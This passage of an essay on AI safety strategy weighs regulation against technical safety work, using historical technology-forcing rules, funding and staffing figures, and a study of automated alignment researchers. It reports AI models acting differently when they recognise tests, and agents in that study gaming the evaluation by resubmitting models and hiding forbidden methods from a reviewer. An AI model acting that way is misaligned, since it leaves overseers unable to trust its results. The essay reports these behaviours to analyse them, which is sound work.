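Better measurement also didn't end the opposition. In April 2026, eleven European gas and fuel organisations asked for simpler import requirements. The industry warned of energy shortages, but environmental groups disputed this. Oil & Gas 360's *EU moves to delay methane rule penalties for oil and gas imports* reports that 17 of the 27 member states wanted changes to the import rules. Conflict in the Middle East was already reducing supplies, and the Commission recommended that member states suspend penalties from 2027 to 2029, though most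 had not yet set any. Rorke and Porterfield (2026), in *Fake It ‘til You Make It?*, complain that companies still lack basic guidance and say a limit on the methane emitted per unit of fuel will follow in 2030.

The methane case therefore supports part of Steinhardt's argument. Measurement can make a rule possible and may shame a company into repairing a leak, but a government that fears running short of gas may still be unwilling to enforce the rule.

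### Milk

The history of milk pasteurisation fits Steinhardt's argument better. Louis Pasteur developed his heat treatment in the 1860s, originally for wine. In 1893 the merchant Nathan Straus began opening depots in New York that sold pasteurised milk to poor families at subsidised prices. Steinhardt says such depots proved there was a market, and that commercial investment then brought the cost down. In 1908 Chicago became the first large American city to require pasteurisation.

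Here a working remedy was on sale well before the rule. Some people still objected to it, including dairymen who didn't want to buy the equipment and doctors who preferred raw milk from inspected herds, but they couldn't plausibly claim that nobody knew how to comply.

The dates don't show that low cost alone made safe milk normal. Steinhardt himself credits mandatory standards with a large reduction in typhoid outbreaks. He gives no prices, so it is unclear how much costs fell before the mandates and how much they fell afterwards, when every dairy in a city needed the same equipment. The depots also depended on a philanthropist, who paid for safe milk before buyers would pay for it or the law required it. AI safety funders play a similar role when they pay for safeguards that developers don't yet have to use.

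### What came first, and what happened to the cost

| Rule | What existed at the time | Expected burden | Main opponents | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | A crude converter | Carmakers warned of shutdowns | Carmakers | Production continued, but the limits took effect five or six years late |
| CFCs, 1987 | Known chemicals, not ready for industry | Substitutes at 5–10 times the price of CFCs | DuPont until 1986, European producers | Below 1986 forecasts for the main CFCs, above 1988 forecasts |
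| Methane in EU imports, 2024 | Satellites that could find large leaks | Industry warned of shortages | Gas companies, many member states | Import duties start in 2027 |
| Milk, Chicago, 1908 | Pasteurised milk already on sale | New equipment for dairies | Some dairymen and doctors | Fell, according to Steinhardt, but he gives no figures |

Of Steinhardt's two mechanisms, measurement generally came before the rule, but a cheap remedy clearly came first only for milk. Regulators could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile, and scientists had measured CFCs in the air and the ozone hole before governments met in Montreal. Governments signed the treaty while scientists were still debating what caused the hole, so the measurements didn't have to settle every question. For cars and CFCs, engineers had a promising idea that was too crude or expensive for companies to adopt voluntarily, and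 the rule gave companies a reason to finish developing it.

Power stations followed a similar course. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from their smoke, and found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated more invention than public spending on research did.

These are famous cases, though, which tend to be successes. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares forecasts with later costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast total was too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Unexpected new technology was a common reason for the overestimates, but some rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less. A rule on the ovens that make coke for steelworks, for example, cost far less than forecast largely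 because companies didn't fully comply. For rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency, forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution were too low about as often as they were too high.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, did better, with unit costs consistently lower than forecast. Some in industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 further comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Legislators can reasonably expect engineers to find some savings after a rule passes, but shouldn't count on costs falling tenfold.

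### Where the comparison with AI fails

Technology-forcing rules worked for cars and CFCs partly because engineers knew roughly where to look for solutions. The same is true of some AI safeguards. Filters that block questions about weapons already work fairly well, so lawmakers could require a lower failure rate than today's filters achieve and expect engineers to reach it. But nobody has even a crude method for reliably aligning a system much more capable than the people supervising it, so lawmakers who set a deadline for that would be betting that someone invents a method in time.

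Measuring success would also be harder. A laboratory can confirm that a new car emits 90% less carbon monoxide. If a rule cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 99%. Legislators would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked from a decade without a catastrophe, and would have to rely on tests of the models. For frequent harms, such as fraud by AI agents, they could count cases, much as regulators measure pollution.

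Even exhaust tests could give misleading results. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. John German, a former EPA official interviewed by Hagerty, helped uncover this. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and their developer may not know, because nobody programmed them to do so.

The problem that safeguards must solve also changes faster in AI. Carbon monoxide stayed the same while carmakers learned to control it, but people who attack AI safeguards keep changing their methods and developers keep replacing the models. The last of the 1970 exhaust limits took effect eleven years after the Act, about as long as OpenAI has existed. CFC substitutes raised a milder version of this difficulty because some of them also damaged the ozone layer, and in 1990 Congress provided for an eventual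 ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had warned that even the possibility of such limits would discourage investment in substitutes. AI developers may likewise hesitate to spend heavily on a safeguard that regulators could reject two years later.

Finally, carmakers could recover from a missed deadline. Another year of smog harmed people, but engineers could try again. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is too widespread to change easily. Johnson thinks cars show that Collingridge exaggerated, since regulation helped to transform them long after they became widespread. But new cars gradually replace old ones, while copies of a published AI model can circulate indefinitely, and no later rule can undo a catastrophe.

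For the most dangerous systems, a technology-forcing rule would therefore have to forbid release until the developer met the standard, rather than allow sales until a deadline. The US Supreme Court accepted similarly strict rules in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), when it let states set pollution limits that a power company could not feasibly meet, even if its plant had to close. But governments have often relaxed rules on products they depended on. Congress gave carmakers extra years, and the European Commission recommended suspending methane fines to protect gas supplies. A government that relies on AI for economic growth or defence would face similar pressure to allow the release of an unsafe model.

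## How to divide people and money

Someone who expects governments to give in to pressure against AI regulation could fund safeguards cheap enough that companies will use them even if the law doesn't require it, or fund a campaign to persuade governments to resist it. To compare the two, they would need to estimate how much risk each would remove for the same effort, which depends on what developers already do.

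### Buying safety with usefulness

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed, for safety. Better safety technology provides more safety for each unit of usefulness given up. With a larger safety budget, the developer gives up more usefulness, which could mean adding safeguards or, at the extreme, not releasing a model.

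Suppose a developer is willing to give up 5% of usefulness for safety, and each 1% it gives up removes 4% of the original risk. The risk falls by 20%. If researchers double the reduction to 8% for each 1% given up, the risk falls by 40%. It also falls by 40% if employees instead persuade the company to give up 10%. If both succeed, it falls by 80%. The research therefore removes an extra 20 percentage points of the original risk when the developer gives up 5%, and an extra 40 when it gives up 10%. Actual returns would diminish, because a sensible developer first adopts the safeguards that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost.

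The model assumes that the developer chooses the safeguards that remove the most risk for their cost. The essay describes two situations where this is reasonable. A developer may share the safety advocate's beliefs but be in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it distrusts is a year behind. Or it may care less about safety but employ valuable people who care a lot and could quit. In that case, it agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose which ones to ask for. They can also tell whether the company keeps its word because they work there.

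In the first situation, anything that makes the developer more powerful, even capability research, can lead it to spend more on safety. According to the essay, this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and hacking. If a developer already weighed every danger correctly, only better technology would help, since pressure to spend more on safety would make it spend too much. Pressure helps if developers underrate the danger from their own systems.

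The author says the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them most cheaply. A legislature that wants to require a particular safeguard has to pick it in advance, prefer one that outsiders can check, and protect the text from lobbyists. A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore the efficient choice. But the author expects companies to impose a risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly allow, so if a company shows that it meets a legal limit, the author will suspect the risk assessment.

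Which safeguards are worth inventing depends partly on who is putting pressure on developers. Suppose safeguard A removes 30% of the risk and reduces usefulness by 2%, but only the company can tell whether it is working. Safeguard B removes 15% of the risk and reduces usefulness by 3%, and an inspector can check it. Employees bargaining with their own company should ask for A. A regulator should require B, because a company that only wants to satisfy the regulator might install a half-hearted version of A that removes 5%. If most of the pressure on developers will come from regulators, research on B may be worth more even though A is the better safeguard. The author favours research on control partly because outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment.

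### Effectiveness and coverage

The Redwood model describes one developer. When there are several, the effect of a safeguard also depends on how many of them use it. Let $e$ be the share of risk that a safeguard removes where developers use it, and $c$ the share of risky activity it covers. If all activity is equally risky, total risk falls by

$$R = e \times c$$

A safeguard that halves the risk and covers 40% of activity lowers total risk by 20%. Raising its effectiveness from 50% to 60% would increase that reduction to 24%, while a rule that extended coverage from 40% to 50% would increase it to 25%. In this case, the rule lowers risk slightly more than the engineering does.

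At 90% coverage, the same engineering adds nine points because more developers use the improvement, while another ten points of coverage would still add five. Regulatory success has more than doubled the value of technical work, and if both kinds of work cost the same, the next grant should go to engineers. The two are equally valuable when coverage reaches 50%, the same level as effectiveness.

A funder that can afford five steps of ten percentage points each should therefore split them between effectiveness and coverage. Spending all five on effectiveness would make the safeguard perfect but bring the total reduction to only 40%. Spending all five on coverage would bring it to 45%, and spending two on effectiveness and three on coverage would bring it to 49%.

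The costs will probably differ, though. If engineering that adds ten points of effectiveness costs $10 million and the rule that adds ten points of coverage costs $20 million, the engineering removes 0.4 points of risk per million dollars and the rule removes 0.25. At 40% coverage, the rule is the better purchase only if it costs less than 1.25 times as much as the engineering.

The table changes other assumptions one at a time, starting from a safeguard that halves the risk.

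| Assumption | Ten more points of effectiveness add | Ten more points of coverage add |
|---|---|---|
| 40% coverage | 4 points | 5 points |
| 90% coverage | 9 points | 5 points |
| 40% coverage, and the engineering also makes the safeguard cheaper, which adds five points of coverage | 7 points | 5 points |
| 40% coverage, but those developers cause only 20% of the risk | 2 points | 6.7 points |
| 40% coverage, and attackers can always switch to an unprotected developer | 0 points | 0 points |

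The third row is the best case for technical work, because some developers adopt a cheaper safeguard without a rule. But if the more effective safeguard is more expensive and coverage drops to 30%, the total reduction falls from 20% to 18%.

The fourth row may be more realistic than the first, because careful developers tend to adopt safeguards before others do and probably cause less than their share of the risk. If so, a rule that reaches the other developers covers more risk per unit of activity.

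In the last row, the outcome depends on the least careful developer. Neither a better safeguard nor a slightly broader rule helps while attackers can switch to a developer that isn't covered, but covering the last developer removes half of the risk at once. A campaign with a 10% chance of achieving full coverage is therefore worth five points on average. Making the safeguard ten points more effective is worth only one point on average, because the improvement matters only if the campaign succeeds. Both kinds of work are necessary in this case, and a funder who doubts that full coverage is possible should look for work that doesn't depend on it.

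All of these figures are invented, and they leave out any extra risk that developers might take in response to a safeguard. Nobody has measured effectiveness and coverage across the industry for any real safeguard, so a funder has to guess both from what is known about which companies use which safeguards.

### How many people and how much money

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety is from September 2025. Its compiler searched for AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on the subject. The total was about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

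These numbers are rough. A researcher at one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. Someone at another institute thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on advanced AI. The count is a better measure of the staff of AI safety organisations than of the whole field, because it misses many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way.

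"Non-technical" also covers more than regulatory work. By the list's labels, 79 of the 489 people listed are at advocacy organisations, 181 at research or forecasting organisations, and 223 at governance bodies, including think tanks and the EU's AI Office. The other six work on whistleblowing or as watchdogs.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiles similar estimates of funding. The amounts it lists add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of them are best guesses, some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and two funders have no figure for 2025. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and most government spending.

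More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It has also hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but gives no figure for its policy funding.

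Neither source divides the money between technical and regulatory work, so we can't tell from them which receives more per person. The large grants Coefficient describes are mostly for research, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. But some funders concentrate on rules, such as Astralis, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026. It supports AI governance in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, and its grantees include the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI.

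Funding has grown much faster than the number of people. The number of technical staff rose by about 21% a year, while the funding Manifund lists roughly tripled in one year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year, though only part of that would reach AI safety. Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. For the next year or two, an experienced researcher, lawyer or grantmaker may therefore be harder to replace than a million dollars.

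### Work that companies would do anyway

A common argument for funding regulation is that companies will do the useful technical work themselves. They want products that follow instructions, they fear bad publicity, and they can pay researchers more than a charity can. If a company would have invented a safeguard a year later, an outside researcher who invents it now contributes one year of its benefits.

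Safety research from outside the dedicated safety organisations is growing. An automated classification of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences labelled 0.3% as safety research in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. It found a connection to dedicated safety organisations or funders for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, and for 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. These figures are approximate because the classifier read only titles and abstracts and missed work published elsewhere.

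The growth is uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and 457 were about alignment training. Only 26 were about policy and governance, and nine about control. Much control research appears outside these conferences, so nine is an underestimate. Still, the argument that others will do the work is weaker for less popular topics.

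Companies also have less reason to pay for some kinds of research. They gain little from inventing a safeguard that negligence law would then require them to use, or from measuring how often their product reinforces a user's delusions. Outside researchers working on these subjects are less likely to duplicate a company's work. The choice of project may matter more than the choice between technical safety work and regulation.

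### Is policy crowded or neglected?

Steinhardt advises technical people against moving into politics, which he calls crowded and full of experienced operators. The Counterfactual, a blog that calls for spending billions on media campaigns and lobbying, says the safety side is badly outnumbered. It reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the best-known safety groups, spent $310,000. This compares an entire industry with a single group, but the gap is still very large.

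Both descriptions can be accurate, because a field full of opponents is different from a field full of allies who are already doing what a newcomer would do. If each side's influence on a bill equalled its share of lobbying money, an extra $1 million would raise the CAIS Action Fund's share from 0.3% to 1.2% against opponents spending $105 million. If the fund already had $50 million, the extra million would raise its share only from 32.3% to 32.7%. The extra million would therefore add about twice as much influence at the fund's current budget, even though the opposition is the same size in both cases. In practice, a 1.2% share may change nothing, since a lobbying group probably has to reach a certain size before legislators notice it.

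Voters' interest in AI affects how much lobbying can achieve. The Counterfactual cites a spring 2026 poll in which only 24% of voters rated AI as important, placing it near the bottom of 30 issues. It argues that advertising could turn mild support for rules into votes. If the concern about AI that helped Democrats win Congress in November lasts, money spent on drafting and promoting bills could achieve more in 2027 than in 2025. That concern also makes an awareness campaign less neglected than it was in the spring.

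Several leading developers adopted safeguards before any law mentioned them, so The Counterfactual goes too far when it also claims that technical advances are optional without legislation. It makes a better argument about harms that come from using a system exactly as intended. For example, alignment research can't determine how much human oversight the military needs before a strike.

### Research or advocacy

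People who favour regulatory work disagree about which part of it is short of staff. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays, estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argues that advocates should outnumber researchers. Its opening post was partly a fundraiser for the author's own organisation. The author thinks people understand developers' bad incentives well enough, and that changing them takes political effort that research can't replace.

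*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argues that a new field needs some abstract research but that AI governance has largely finished this stage. Even when a legislature is hostile, advocates can bring court cases, organise boycotts, or press for changes to a company's charter or a voluntary standard.

The series doesn't compare advocacy with technical safety research, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its author doesn't object to technical research and expects companies to adopt most good technical ideas soon after they are invented. In the coverage example, that would mean high coverage even without a rule, which favours engineering. The author still wants advocacy because some precautions, such as not building a system at all, cost too much for any company to take voluntarily.

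The staff count gives a similar ratio of researchers to advocates, about 2.3 to one excluding the governance bodies. But we can't tell from the ratio which kind of person is scarcer. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because standards weren't ready, so there is unmet demand for people who can turn a broad duty into a test. This work is research, though less abstract than the kind the series criticises. Advocacy also has a larger downside than research, which usually just wastes money when it fails. A careless campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or get a weak rule passed that blocks a better one.

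### Skills and money don't move equally easily

Steinhardt's objection to switching fields depends on comparative advantage, meaning what a person does best relative to the alternatives. Suppose an engineer can do four units of technical work a year or one of policy work, and a lawyer can do one unit of technical work or three of policy work. Even if a unit of policy work is worth two units of technical work, the engineer produces 4 units of value by staying in technical work and 2 by switching. The lawyer produces 6 in policy and 1 in technical work. Both should stay in their fields, even though each unit of policy work is worth more.

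A funder that can pay only one of them should reach a different conclusion, because it can hire either person. With these figures, it should hire the lawyer. "Policy deserves more" can therefore be good advice for a funder even when it is bad advice for an engineer.

Steinhardt recommends that engineers build measurement and auditing tools that regulators can use. This makes the engineers' work more useful to policy without requiring them to become lobbyists. The example also overstates what people early in their careers would lose by switching, since they have less expertise to give up and can still train for either field.

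A funder's ties to AI companies can make its money harder to use for regulatory work. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it might hesitate to fund a campaign for strict rules on OpenAI, and legislators might distrust the campaign if it did. Coefficient gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in to keep its policy funding independent. If much of the new money comes from people who grew rich from AI companies, independent money for regulatory work may remain scarce even when money for research is plentiful. A funder without such ties therefore has a reason to spend more on policy than it would if it considered only its own estimate of each field's value.

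The number of grantmakers also limits both kinds of work. According to The Counterfactual, Coefficient's technical safety team distributed $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, or about $47 million each. A good grantmaker could therefore affect more research than most researchers do, if there are enough capable people to fund.

### More money or more time

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* compares the two with a simple model. Alignment progress depends on how long researchers have before someone builds a superintelligent system and on how many trained experts are working on it. Twice the time gives twice the progress. Twice the experts give less than that, because some tasks take time however many people work on them. The essay's figures correspond to

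$$P = k\,T\sqrt{N}$$

where $P$ is progress, $T$ is time, $N$ is the number of experts, and $k$ is how productive the work is.

If regulation doubles the time available, the number of experts may double as well, because more people have time to train. Progress would then be $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, times as great. If funding doubles instead, and the number of experts doubles with it, progress is about 1.4 times as great. To produce as much progress as the regulation, funding would have to rise eightfold, from $0.2 billion a year to $1.6 billion.

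The essay still suggests that increasing funding may be easier than adding time. Its guess is that doubling the time would mean a ten-year delay, which AI companies would fight because it would cost them $5 trillion in expected value. Increasing alignment funding eightfold would cost an extra $1.4 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the American military budget of $800 billion.

The eightfold figure depends heavily on the square root, which the essay offers only as a very rough estimate.

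| How progress grows with the number of experts | Effect of doubling time and experts | Funding needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 4 times | $0.8 billion a year |
| With the square root | 2.8 times | $1.6 billion a year |
| With the fourth root | 2.4 times | $6.4 billion a year |

Money is a good substitute for time if researchers work well in parallel, but it quickly becomes an expensive one if they mostly have to wait for one another's results. Delay may also be less useful than the model implies if it comes mainly in the early years, when AI systems are less helpful for studying alignment.

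The funding increase has largely happened. The $1.85 billion in Manifund's list is more than the $1.6 billion called for in the essay, although it covers more than alignment research. But progress in the model depends on the number of experts rather than on funding, and the number of technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025, which would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. Training an expert takes years, so funders can't speed up progress soon with money alone.

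The model also assumes that developers will adopt whatever researchers discover, and it treats regulation only as a way to gain time. If developers would otherwise apply safeguards to only 40% of risky activity, a rule that raised this to 80% would double the benefit of the same research without delaying anyone. Such a rule would probably cost the industry far less than $5 trillion, so the essay compares funding with the most expensive form of regulation.

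### When research becomes cheap

AI systems that do alignment research could relieve the shortage of experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct bad behaviour in other models. Two of the three authors have positions with Anthropic.

They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure:

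- Deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).
- Complying with jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output.
- Power seeking, and reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a goal but not what the user wanted.
- Social bias and violations of privacy.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude then checked the code for cheating. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's methods.

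Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one each method closed on each benchmark, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scored 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method scored zero overall if at least one benchmark didn't improve. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

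Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, but the agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips used to train the models.

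Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison. Each person submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. The study shows that this kind of automated search is now cheap, but it can't show that agents are better researchers than people.

In a second test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it used about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from an automated audit of only the ten chosen failures, so they don't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

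The agents need a benchmark to improve on, but the most worrying failures don't have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned system, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, now leads Resolution, which says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it still intends to automate alignment research. It argues that theoretical work offers more ways to check an answer than improving a benchmark score does.

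In Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but some agents tried to hide forbidden methods from the reviewer. More capable agents might hide cheating better.

If automation works for measurable failures, adoption could limit progress on those failures more than effectiveness does. Suppose agents raise a safeguard's effectiveness from 50% to 90% while coverage stays at 40%. The total reduction in risk rises from 20% to 36%. Raising effectiveness the last ten points, to 100%, would then add only four points to that reduction, while raising coverage by ten points would add nine.

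Cheap research may also raise coverage. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a developer that can fix a problem with a few thousand examples has less reason to refuse. But low cost doesn't help if the developer doesn't consider the behaviour a problem, or profits from it. A chatbot company may know how to make its product less flattering and still prefer the version that keeps people talking. Then a customer, court or regulator has to give it a reason to adopt the fix.

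Human technical work would still be in short supply where nobody can yet tell a good answer from a bad one. Engineers who used to develop training methods could build benchmarks for failures that no existing benchmark measures. Automated researchers need those benchmarks to improve a model, and regulators need them to check whether a developer has used the improvement.
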